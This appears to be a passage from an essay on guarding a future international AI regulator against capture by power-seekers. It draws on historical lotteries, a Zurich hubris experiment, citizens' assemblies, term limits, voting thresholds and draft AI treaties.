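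Ambitious people can still try to get onto the list of candidates, rig the draw, or win over the people it picks. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to use lotteries. It argues that winning a rigorous contest encourages some leaders to abuse their power, and that leaders who know they owe their posts partly to luck will behave better.

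### Athens, Venice and Basel

The Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC filled most public posts by lot. Each year they drew 500 men over 30 to serve on a council that prepared business for the assembly of all citizens. Nobody could serve on the council for more than two years in a lifetime. They also drew lots to choose the councillor who would chair the council and keep the state seal and the keys to the treasuries. He held this post for a night and a day and could never hold it again. By the fourth century, jurors learned only on the morning of a trial which court they would sit in, which made it hard to bribe them beforehand.

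The Athenians elected their generals instead of choosing them by lot, and a general could serve year after year. In *The Democracy Manifesto*, Waxman and McCulloch (2021) want to replace all elections with lotteries, but they acknowledge that Greek elites kept an outsized role because they were better at governing and persuading. Women, slaves and foreign residents had no part in either the lotteries or the elections.

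Venice was an aristocratic republic, and its nobles worried that one family would take permanent control of the office of Doge, the head of state, who served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, they chose him by a procedure that Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out in ten rounds:

1. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council, the assembly of nobles.
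2. A lottery reduced the 30 to 9.
3. The 9 chose 40 people, each of whom needed at least 7 votes.
4. A lottery reduced the 40 to 12.
5. The 12 chose 25 people, each with at least 9 votes.
6. A lottery reduced the 25 to 9.
7. The 9 chose 45 people, each with at least 7 votes.
8. A lottery reduced the 45 to 11.
9. The 11 chose 41 people, each with at least 9 votes.
10. The 41 elected the Doge, who needed at least 25 votes.

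No committee could include two members of the same family, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Campaigning was a crime against the state. The electors stayed in a wing of the palace with boarded windows until they finished, which took about four days on average in the fourteenth century and twelve in the early seventeenth.

In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) calculated how this procedure would treat two disciplined factions. Their formula implies that a faction with 60 per cent of a large electorate would win about 67 per cent of the time, and a faction with 20 per cent about 7 per cent. In a simple majority vote, the larger faction would always win. The Venetian method therefore makes a dominant bloc less certain of winning the office, but gives a small and dangerous group a chance it would not otherwise have. It would suit a regulator whose founders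 feared capture by a majority more than capture by a small group.

No family turned Venice into a hereditary monarchy, but power stayed within a small group of families. The 75 Doges elected by this method shared only 44 surnames, and 70 of them came from families that were already on the Great Council in 1297. The office also had limited appeal. Mowbray and Gollmann note that the Doge had to pay state expenses himself and that strict laws limited what he could do. He had "much magnificence, but little real power", according to a history on a Fordham University website. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Venice's stability came from the lottery and how much from the weakness of the office.

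Genoa's new constitution of 1528 also combined lots with votes, but did much worse. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the Genoese rounds and found that the elaborate procedure was heavily biased, however fair it might look, and could not have brought peace among the nobles.

Basel turned to lotteries because a few families dominated its councils and bribery was common. In 1688 the city began to exclude a random third of the voters just before each election, so that anyone who had bribed them would have wasted the money. According to *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025), this often only made corruption more expensive. In 1718 the city made the final choice itself random.

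The University of Basel, where the same families had interfered in appointments, adopted a version called the "selection from three". According to Berger and colleagues, candidates for a professorship first sent proof of their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. If two or three were eligible, a lottery chose between them. If more were eligible, the professors split by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a lottery chose among the three nominees.

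Johann Bernoulli, a mathematician at the university, welcomed the city's reform in 1718. A few years later his son Daniel, later famous for his work on fluids, applied for two chairs at Basel and lost both draws. This looks like a waste of talent, although the lottery was partly meant to stop well-connected people from counting on a chair. The lottery did not make the university flourish, and in 1724 the city's Grand Council asked why it was in decline. According to the University of Basel's *Endless discussions about reform*, the professors mainly blamed a lack of regard from the city's elite and suggested higher salaries.

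The effects on the city's politics are clearer. Geweke and Rost used records of 1,202 politicians between 1666 and 1794 to compare Basel with Zurich, which had similar problems but never adopted lotteries. After 1718, seats on Basel's most powerful council became less concentrated in a few families than seats on Zurich's. Merchants gained top posts at the expense of people who lived off property and investments. Fewer people pursued a career in office, because they could no longer count on getting the posts they wanted. This is good evidence that a lottery discourages people from organising their lives around winning power.

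Craftsmen gained nothing, because the same kind of people still drew up the shortlists. The comparison also covers only two cities, which differed in other ways. A revolt in Basel in 1691 strengthened the city's larger council, and Basel's clergy supported reform, while Zurich's clergy supported the government.

### An experiment with 864 students

To test whether lotteries improve leaders' behaviour, Berger and colleagues recruited 864 students in Zurich and divided them at random into groups of six. Each student answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. The groups then got their leaders by one of three methods, with 48 groups for each:

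- *competition*, in which the student with the highest score became leader;
- *pure lottery*, in which the computer picked any of the six;
- *mixed selection*, in which the computer picked one of the three highest scorers, as at Basel.

Each leader chose one of four ways to divide money with the five followers, who had no say. Each unit of this money was worth about 11 US cents.

| Choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group total |
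|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Standard | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

Berger and colleagues counted the last two choices as abuse of power. A leader who chose the very selfish division instead of the equal one gained about $18 and cost each follower about $22. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students had said how a leader should divide the money. Fewer than 4 per cent of the groups favoured the selfish division, and none favoured the very selfish one.

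The experimenters also asked the students how many questions they thought they had answered correctly. They called those who guessed too high overconfident, and predicted that competition would make these students behave worse.

| Method | Abuse by overconfident leaders | Abuse by other leaders | Abuse by all leaders | Leaders' average score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) | 15.5 |
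| Pure lottery | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 11.8 |
| Mixed selection | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) | 12.1 |

Overconfident leaders abused their power much less often after mixed selection than after competition. If the method made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2.5 per cent of the time. A statistical model that accounted for each leader's degree of overconfidence gave a similar result. For leaders well above average in overconfidence, the estimated rate of abuse was 42 per cent after competition, 32 per cent after a pure lottery and 10 per cent after mixed selection.

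But the other leaders behaved worse after mixed selection, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, so Berger and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods across all leaders. They set the other leaders aside because they define hubris as something only overconfident people can have. A regulator would care about abuse by anyone, so the figures for all leaders matter more to it. The method of selection may also have influenced who counted as overconfident, because the students estimated their scores after learning whether they would lead.

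Leaders chosen by mixed selection, which was meant to preserve competence, scored more than three points lower than those chosen by competition and barely higher than those chosen by pure lottery. This was partly due to chance, because the students assigned to mixed selection happened to know slightly less. Choosing from the top three of six also rules out only the bottom half, and a larger pool would probably have given better leaders.

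The stakes were tiny compared with control of a regulator. The students earned about $30 for 45 minutes, and each leader made a single decision. Berger and colleagues think the effect might be stronger among chief executives, who tend to be more narcissistic than students, but nobody has tested this. The students also didn't choose whether to compete, so the experiment gives some evidence of how the method of selection changes people's behaviour in power, but none of whether a lottery keeps out people who want power too much.

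### Who accepts the invitation

Even a perfectly fair lottery can produce a biased panel if people are free to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of a population has low concern about catastrophe, and that a regime draws a panel of 15 from the whole population. The chance that at least eight members have low concern is the sum, for k from 8 to 15, of

C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15 − k)

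where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 15. This comes to about 0.4 per cent.

Now suppose that people with low concern accept the invitation 30 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 per cent, perhaps because people excited about a technology are keener to help run it. Of every 1,000 people invited, 60 with low concern and 40 others accept. People with low concern therefore make up 60 per cent of the volunteers, and a panel drawn from the volunteers has a low-concern majority about 79 per cent of the time. The bias could equally run the other way, with frightened people most eager to serve.

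Acceptance rates are low enough in practice for self-selection to matter. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend, or 2.5 per cent of those invited. Among these volunteers, 49 per cent had higher education and 7 per cent placed themselves on the political right, compared with 44 per cent and 11 per cent of everyone who answered. Non-response may have caused a larger bias, but nobody knows the views of the 90 per cent who never answered.

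Compulsory service would remove most of this bias, as it does for juries in many countries, though some people would still have good excuses. If 90 per cent of those with low concern served and 70 per cent of the others did, the low-concern share of the pool would be about 24 per cent, and the chance of a low-concern majority would be about 1.5 per cent, compared with 79 per cent. But a global regime could not fine people who refused to serve. It would rely on national governments to enforce the duty, and some of them would excuse whomever they liked. Good pay, childcare and a right to return to one's job might achieve much the same result without compulsion.

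A weighted draw corrects for an unrepresentative pool by giving members of under-represented groups a higher chance of selection. In the example, each concerned volunteer would need to be six times as likely to be selected as each of the others to bring the low-concern share back to 20 per cent. EPFL used weights for age, sex, education and political position, and the share of members with higher education fell to 37.5 per cent. Such weights correct a bias in concern about catastrophe only to the extent that concern correlates with those traits.

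The organisers could have tried to weight directly by concern, because the questionnaire asked people how worried they were that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable (63 per cent were very or extremely worried). Volunteers have little reason to lie about this when an assembly has no power, but if seats on the panel carried real power, people who wanted one would soon learn which answer improved their chances.

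### Competence, influence and accountability

A regulator could let a panel drawn by lot from the public decide how much risk the public should bear for a given benefit, since engineers have no special authority on that question. It could leave inspection to specialists, because someone picked at random could not judge whether a laboratory has hidden a dangerous training run. This division of work addresses the most common objection to sortition, which is that most people don't know enough to govern. For specialist posts, the regulator could use Basel's method and draw lots among qualified people.

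Shortlists bring back some of the danger that the lottery removes, because whoever controls the list controls the result. A longer list limits this control but lets in weaker candidates. Basel lengthened its list from three names to six in 1740.

In Clearer Thinking's *When voting fails* (2025), a podcast interview, the economist Nicholas Gruen recommends "elections without candidates", in which nobody stands and electors look for the best person. He gives the example of cardinals choosing a pope. This method should find more competent people than a lottery would, while giving open ambition less chance to succeed. But people can still campaign quietly. In Venice, Francesco Foscari's supporters allegedly got him elected Doge in 1423 by voting for a candidate nobody wanted until other electors moved to Foscari, then switching to him themselves. He served for 34 years, longer than any other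 Doge.

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that jurors are often confused, and said he knew of some who had not understood the standard of proof. Gruen replied that jurors at least try to find the right answer, whereas legislators debating gun control do not. This is a reasonable argument for preferring juries to parliaments, but a less convincing one for preferring them to a technical agency, whose staff usually do try to find the right answer.

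People without expertise also depend on whoever informs them. EPFL's AI centre organised and helped pay for the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors was a main speaker on both days set aside for learning. By the end, members had a more favourable view of AI, and they asked for long-term public funding of AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient. This doesn't prove manipulation. Members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey. But no comparison group heard from different speakers, so nobody can say how much the choice of speakers mattered.

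Michigan is a more serious example because its panel has real power. Since 2020, a commission of 13 citizens has set the boundaries of electoral districts. The state draws the members at random from applicants, with places for both main parties and for independents. Gruen credits the commission with cleaning up the practice of drawing districts to favour one party. In December 2023, however, a federal court struck down 13 districts around Detroit because the commission had drawn them mainly by race. The commissioners had no partisan plan, but they had followed the advice of their own lawyers and consultants and lacked the knowledge to see that it was wrong.

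A regulator could reduce this dependence by letting the panel call its own witnesses and requiring it to hear from critics of any company whose case it is deciding. It could also draw the panel's advisers by lot from a list of qualified people. These measures wouldn't help much if nearly all the experts worked for the same few companies.

Members chosen by lot do not face re-election, so the public cannot hold them to account by voting them out. The Athenians dealt with this by examining officials when they left office and letting any citizen bring charges. A global panel could publish its reasons and accounts, and an independent court could remove members for taking bribes. But it would be much harder for a court to punish foolish decisions made in good faith.

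### Short terms, rotation and later jobs

Term limits make an office less valuable to anyone who wants lasting control. They also make it more likely that a dangerous director will serve at some point, but for less time. Suppose that each draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerous director. If one director serves for 20 years, there is a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous person holds the office for the whole period. If a new director is drawn every year, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one dangerous director over the same period, but each serves for only a year. The expected number of dangerous years is one in both cases. Short terms are therefore better against a plot that takes years, such as filling the staff with loyalists, and worse against harm that can be done quickly, such as leaking every laboratory's secrets.

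The Venetians shortened their doges' terms without a formal limit, partly by choosing old men. Doges served about seven years on average after 1268, compared with eleven before. Formal limits can also work, as the UN Human Rights Council's limit on consecutive terms has shown.

Term limits also have drawbacks. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run again stole 27 per cent less than those in their last permitted term. The hope of keeping a job can make people behave better, at least where voters find out what they have done. For unelected officials, the audit alone would have to deter misconduct. New officials also rely on permanent staff who know how the organisation works, so a strict term limit may move power from the director to the director's deputies.

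Rotating staff as well can stop officials and companies from building corrupt relationships. In an experimental game described in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink matched potential bribers with a new official in each round. They offered much less than those who dealt with the same official throughout, because a bribe is a poor investment if the official will soon be gone. But an inspector who moves every year never gets to know a laboratory well enough to notice what is missing.

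Inspectors can also be assigned by lot. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors became far more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so these results can't all be credited to random assignment. But they suggest a way to improve the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors.

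Officials can also profit from their decisions after they leave. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A ban on joining regulated companies would have to last long enough that a company could not simply promise an official a job once it ended. Specialists would need compensation, since a ban might cover every employer who wants their skills. Most members of a public panel would be people such as teachers and drivers, who could return to their old jobs.

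### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Interest in using sortition for AI has grown, but no assembly on the subject has held binding power. The Belgian presidency of the European Union convened a citizens' panel on AI in February 2024. According to the Innovation in Politics Institute, this was the first time an EU institution had consulted the public on AI in this way. The Swiss assembly of 2025 produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. EPFL calls them "a working basis" for later debate, and no authority had to adopt them or reply to them.

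The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a 2026 recommendation that Britain set up a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The assembly would have a continuing role in shaping decisions, but not the power to make or block them.

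One argument for giving such bodies more power is that the public seems more cautious than the people now in charge. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are settling the rules in private, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. A panel drawn from the American public would probably start with a large majority for caution. But answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent, and panel members might change their minds once they had heard about the medicines or jobs that would be lost through delay.

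Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporters should examine which questions suit an assembly instead of relying on a general belief in deliberation. Michigan's commission had one well-defined job and a deadline, while the Swiss assembly had four days to cover the role of the state, education, work, copyright and crime. A citizens' panel on AI with a job as narrow as Michigan's might decide whether a regulator could extend an emergency order beyond 30 days. That decision would require far less technical knowledge than writing a safety standard, and officials have their own interest in the outcome.

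Connected by Data, a British campaign group, has set out five models for assemblies on AI, including a global one. A global draw would raise problems that no national assembly has faced. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of selection, a panel of 15 would have about five members from India or China and a roughly even chance of having no American. The United States would be unlikely to obey such a panel. Reserving seats for the leading AI countries might win their consent, but it would give extra weight to the populations that gain most from the technology. Unless the panel kept its votes secret, a member from a dictatorship would have to return home to a government that knew how she had voted.

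## Dividing and limiting the regulator's authority so that there is less to capture

Lotteries and exclusion rules would keep out only some power-seekers, so a regime also has to survive the ones who get in. James Madison expected ambitious people to hold office under the new American constitution. In *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), he defended dividing power among them so that each would resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A global regime built this way would give each official and body so little authority that a power-seeker would gain little by capturing any one of them. But the same limits can stop honest officials from preventing a disaster.

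### Separate bodies for rules, inspection and punishment

Someone who controls a single regulator that writes rules, inspects laboratories and punishes violations can write a rule that only one company breaks, find the violation and close the company. If separate bodies do these jobs, a captor has to control all three to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captor has a 20 per cent chance of controlling each body, and that the chances are independent. The chance of controlling all three is then 0.2^3, or 0.8 per cent.

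A captor who only wants to escape punishment needs to control just one of the bodies, because any of them can let a violation go unpunished. The chance of controlling at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 per cent. Separation therefore protects well against persecution but poorly against impunity, which governments have more often wanted from international bodies.

Nuclear control has this weakness because the International Atomic Energy Agency must leave punishment to the UN Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a veto there can shield their allies as well as themselves. The Baruch Plan would have prevented this. The two bodies are also not fully separate, since the five states with vetoes sit on the agency's board.

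Inspectors may also find a violation but lack the power to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers places such as India and Brazil, describes AI institutes that can measure risks but cannot act on their findings.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes governing AI through separated powers and federalism, but limits its argument to liberal democracies with market economies. A global regime would also include one-party states, where a judge, an inspector and a minister may all answer to the same leadership. Giving such a state one post in each body would not divide its influence. Separation also would not help much if the same AI systems did the work of all the bodies and were loyal to one person.

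### Voting rules and shared pressure

Within each body, the voting rule determines how many members a captor needs. Suppose a council has nine members and a captor controls each one independently with probability 0.2. The formula used earlier for a panel of 15, with nine in place of 15, gives the chance that the captor controls enough members.

A captor who wants to impose a decision must control as many members as the rule requires votes, while one who wants to block a decision needs only enough to leave the others short. On a nine-member board that requires seven votes, for example, three captured members can block a decision.

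| Votes needed | Captured members can impose a decision | Captured members can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0.00005% | 87% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five makes it about 60 times less likely that captured members can impose a decision, but 13 times more likely that they can block one. Which risk matters more depends on what happens if the council does nothing. If a laboratory may train a new model unless the council objects, a blocking minority protects reckless laboratories. If nobody may train one without the council's approval, the same minority can hold up all training until it gets what it wants. A council could therefore require seven votes to close a laboratory permanently and only five to suspend its work for a month.

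These figures are too hopeful because the same pressure can act on many members at once. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while the country held one of the council's rotating seats. A donor that can afford to raise aid to one member can probably afford to raise it for several, and will try hardest when a vote matters most.

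Suppose that in nine years out of ten the captor controls each member with a probability of about 13 per cent, but that in the tenth year a great power is determined to get its way and the probability is 80 per cent. Each member's average is still 20 per cent. The chance that captured members can impose a decision rises from 2 to 10 per cent under simple majority, and from 0.03 to 7.4 per cent when seven votes are needed. Even under unanimity it is 1.3 per cent. The chance that they can block a decision under the seven-vote rule falls from 26 to 20 per cent, because the captured members are concentrated in the tenth year.

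In this example, the seven-vote rule cuts the risk of an imposed decision by only about a quarter. A regime might gain more by choosing members who depend on different allies, lenders and suppliers than by requiring more votes.

### Narrow mandates

Even a captor who wins every vote can do only what the regulator's mandate allows, at least if a court or the member states enforce that mandate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with fairly precise limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their treaty would ban work towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

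Since nobody can tell in advance which system would be capable of that, the draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

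This mandate would be hard to keep narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to lower its limits just as fast. The 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and after that the regulator would have to monitor ordinary computers. To avoid this, the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Checking compliance would mean interviewing and gathering intelligence on the people able to do such research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Anyone who captured the regulator could use the same powers to watch scientists who criticised the regime.

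The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so honest inspectors don't have to prove what a laboratory intended. A captured regulator could use this presumption to treat a rival that exceeded a technical limit as a threat to human survival.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces those who hold power to ask for it again. This worked at Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, ran the system. In return, the United States had to accept a later renegotiation. The 1973 agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT over several years.

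The United States could safely give way, because armed forces had their own satellite systems and the country's survival did not depend on its influence over Intelsat. The leading state in a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be less willing to do so. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests an interim agreement that would last until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that came sooner. By then the leading member might be too strong for anyone to make it renegotiate.

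Expiry dates can also end a regime that is still needed. Suppose that the council of nine must renew the regime every five years, that each renewal takes seven votes, and that captured members always vote against. If each vote has a fresh set of members, each with the original 20 per cent chance of being captured, the regime has a 30 per cent chance of surviving four renewals. If a simple majority were enough, the chance would be 92 per cent.

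Finke (2026) also points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI companies that expect a limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing for a rush, and that lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure. Finke adds that if the limits end only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an accident. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies what its members must achieve before the whole treaty can end.

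Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the member states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a state could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so a member could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty gives a 12-month notice period, during which the other members could ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A short notice period lets a state leave a captured regime quickly, but it also helps a state that wants to race.

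### Outside courts and published decisions

A court outside the regulator can overturn decisions that break the rules. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's order against him because the EU had given him no chance to defend himself. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for such cases in 2009 and removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

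The court had no authority over the Security Council, but the Council depended on European governments to freeze the money, and those governments had to obey the court. As long as a global AI regulator needed national officials to carry out its orders, national courts could restrain it in the same way. They would have much less power over a regulator that could switch off chips remotely.

A legal ruling can also come too late to keep the head of an agency in office. José Bustani headed the international agency that inspects chemical weapons until April 2002, when its member states dismissed him after a campaign led by the United States. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in the post for a year.

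States can also disable a court by refusing to appoint judges. The World Trade Organization's members choose its appeal judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeal court had too few judges left to hear cases. A regime could prevent this by choosing judges by majority vote and letting them stay until someone replaces them. MIRI's draft has no outside court. Disputes would go to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so each would be a judge in its own case.

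Publishing decisions makes capture easier to notice. If a regulator had to publish every licence application, the reasons for its decision and the time it took, anyone could see if one company waited 200 days and a similar one waited 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants a verified slowdown, would have AI companies disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

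Some of this information would help people build dangerous systems. MIRI's draft keeps the details of model tests secret unless the Director-General, the technical body's chief official, decides that releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. A corrupt Director-General could therefore hide the evidence of a bad decision. One remedy would be to let a court, or inspectors from rival states, see the secret details.

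Publishing how each member voted lets a briber check whether a member voted as promised. A council could instead publish its reasons and the vote total but keep individual votes secret. Many governments would probably object, because they could not tell whether their own delegates had followed instructions.

### Verification that leaves officials little to decide

An official has fewer decisions to sell if checking compliance takes no judgement. The monitoring network for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests comes close to this. Its stations record shock waves and radioactive particles, and all member states can get the data and draw their own conclusions, so a corrupt official could not easily hide a test from them. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests but did not prevent them.

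*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that could do something similar for AI. Each advanced chip would have tamper-resistant hardware that could prove what the chip was doing. Governments could use this hardware in several ways:

- *Verification only.* The chip proves that its owner has kept to agreed limits, but does not stop an owner who breaks them.
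- *Fixed rules.* The chip refuses forbidden work, and its rules change only when all or most of the participating states have signed the change.
- *Discretionary control.* Some person or body can restrict a particular user's chips, or shut them down.

Anyone trying to capture a regulator would most want discretionary control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that verification alone would give states no new coercive power. But a state could stop providing proof and start racing, and the others would have to impose sanctions or race too.

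Fixed rules would prevent such a sudden exit, but they are difficult to write. A chip cannot always detect whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger may depend on what people do with the result. A captor could also exploit a requirement that changes be approved unanimously. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how one state might find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving everyone else bound. If a majority could approve changes, no single state could block a repair, but a captured majority could write rules that favoured itself.

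Most of this technology is still at the design stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run. The designers of such a system would have to decide who may sign and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler method of verification, in which a device would tap the data entering and leaving a cluster and keep a record for later checking. Rivals would then not have to trust the chips themselves.

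Even with perfect hardware, people would still have to choose the limits and decide how to respond to violations. The hardware would mainly remove the discretion of inspectors, who could no longer take a bribe to overlook a training run that every member state could see.

### Who votes, who acts and who dismisses

Proposals for AI differ widely in how they divide authority. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies to develop AI that could defend humanity against rogue systems. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would build AGI itself and stop its members from training frontier models elsewhere without its approval. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, has a draft treaty similar to the MIRI draft. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis,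 2026) responds to the Finnish and Norwegian call by proposing a network of independent institutes to evaluate AI models.

| Proposal | Who holds the votes | Who can act in an emergency | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network of laboratories | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | United States 52%; the other founding members 15% between them; the rest for other investors and countries in good standing | Leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches in the data centres | Not specified |
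| Draft treaty on the book's website | 15 states with one vote each, including the Security Council's five permanent members, who have no veto | The Director-General can change technical limits for 30 days; any member state can use force as a last resort | Two-thirds of the council can recall the Director-General |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | United States and China, by consensus | As above, but either country can veto the Director-General's changes | The United States and China together can recall the Director-General |
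| Komaitis' network | No central council | No central emergency power | No central official |

Bengio relies on having several laboratories at about the same level, so that if one fell under a dictator's control or created a rogue AI, the others could oppose it. If five laboratories each have an independent 20 per cent chance of capture, the chance that all five are captured is 0.03 per cent, but the chance that at least one is captured is 67 per cent. Five laboratories are therefore much safer than one if the uncaptured ones can contain a captured one, and more dangerous if they can't. Scher and colleagues expect that AI will make some attacks cheap and defence against them infeasible, with biological weapons as a possible example.

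An umbrella organisation would set standards for the laboratories Bengio proposes and might pool their computing power and part of their funding. Anyone who captured it would have influence over all of them. Bengio wants checks against capture by companies or governments, but he does not say who would appoint the organisation's leaders. He also wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to detect misuse.

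In Forethought's design, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone and its partners could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The nine founding members would hold 67 per cent of the votes between them, so the United States would need the votes of nearly all its partners unless other investors supported it.

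The same nine countries would each hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. If a captor had a 20 per cent chance of controlling each country, independently of the others, it would have a 0.3 per cent chance of controlling at least the six needed to decrypt the model and an 8.6 per cent chance of controlling at least the four needed to keep it locked. The kill switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. If any one country could use them alone, a captor would have an 87 per cent chance of being able to use them too. This body would also own the most powerful AI in the world, so a captor would gain far more from controlling it than from controlling a regulator that only inspected other people's AI.

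The two draft treaties differ most in how they could remove a bad Director-General. Suppose that each council member has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to protect one. In Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China can block a recall, so the chance of a block is 36 per cent. With 15 members and a two-thirds rule, a block takes six members, and the chance is about 6 per cent. The larger council looks safer, but the two countries would be less likely to join a body in which other states could outvote them. *Article III*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, would let six states decide some matters if only ten attended.

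The most dangerous emergency power in these drafts belongs to member states rather than to the Director-General. Under *Article XII* of the website's draft, any member state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. It would have to publish its reasons, target only the dangerous work and stop when the threat ended, and the council would review the attack afterwards. MIRI's draft has a similar clause. If its council needed consensus to condemn an attack, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. A power-seeking state could use either clause as a pretext for an attack it already wanted to make. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that the people who wrote the website's draft are not experts in international law.

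Komaitis's proposal would leave the least authority for anyone to capture. He points out that no single organisation runs the internet, and that separate bodies coordinate its technical standards, addresses and names. After the Morris worm, a piece of self-copying software, disrupted much of the network in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up many response teams. In 1990 some of these teams formed an association to share what they learned. Komaitis wants AI institutes in many countries to work in the same way, testing models by comparable methods and passing on warnings.

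Such a network could expose a dangerous model but could not stop anyone from building one. It would also depend on companies for access to their models. Komaitis wants accreditation to show which institutes are secure enough for that access, but whoever granted accreditation could keep critics out. He acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

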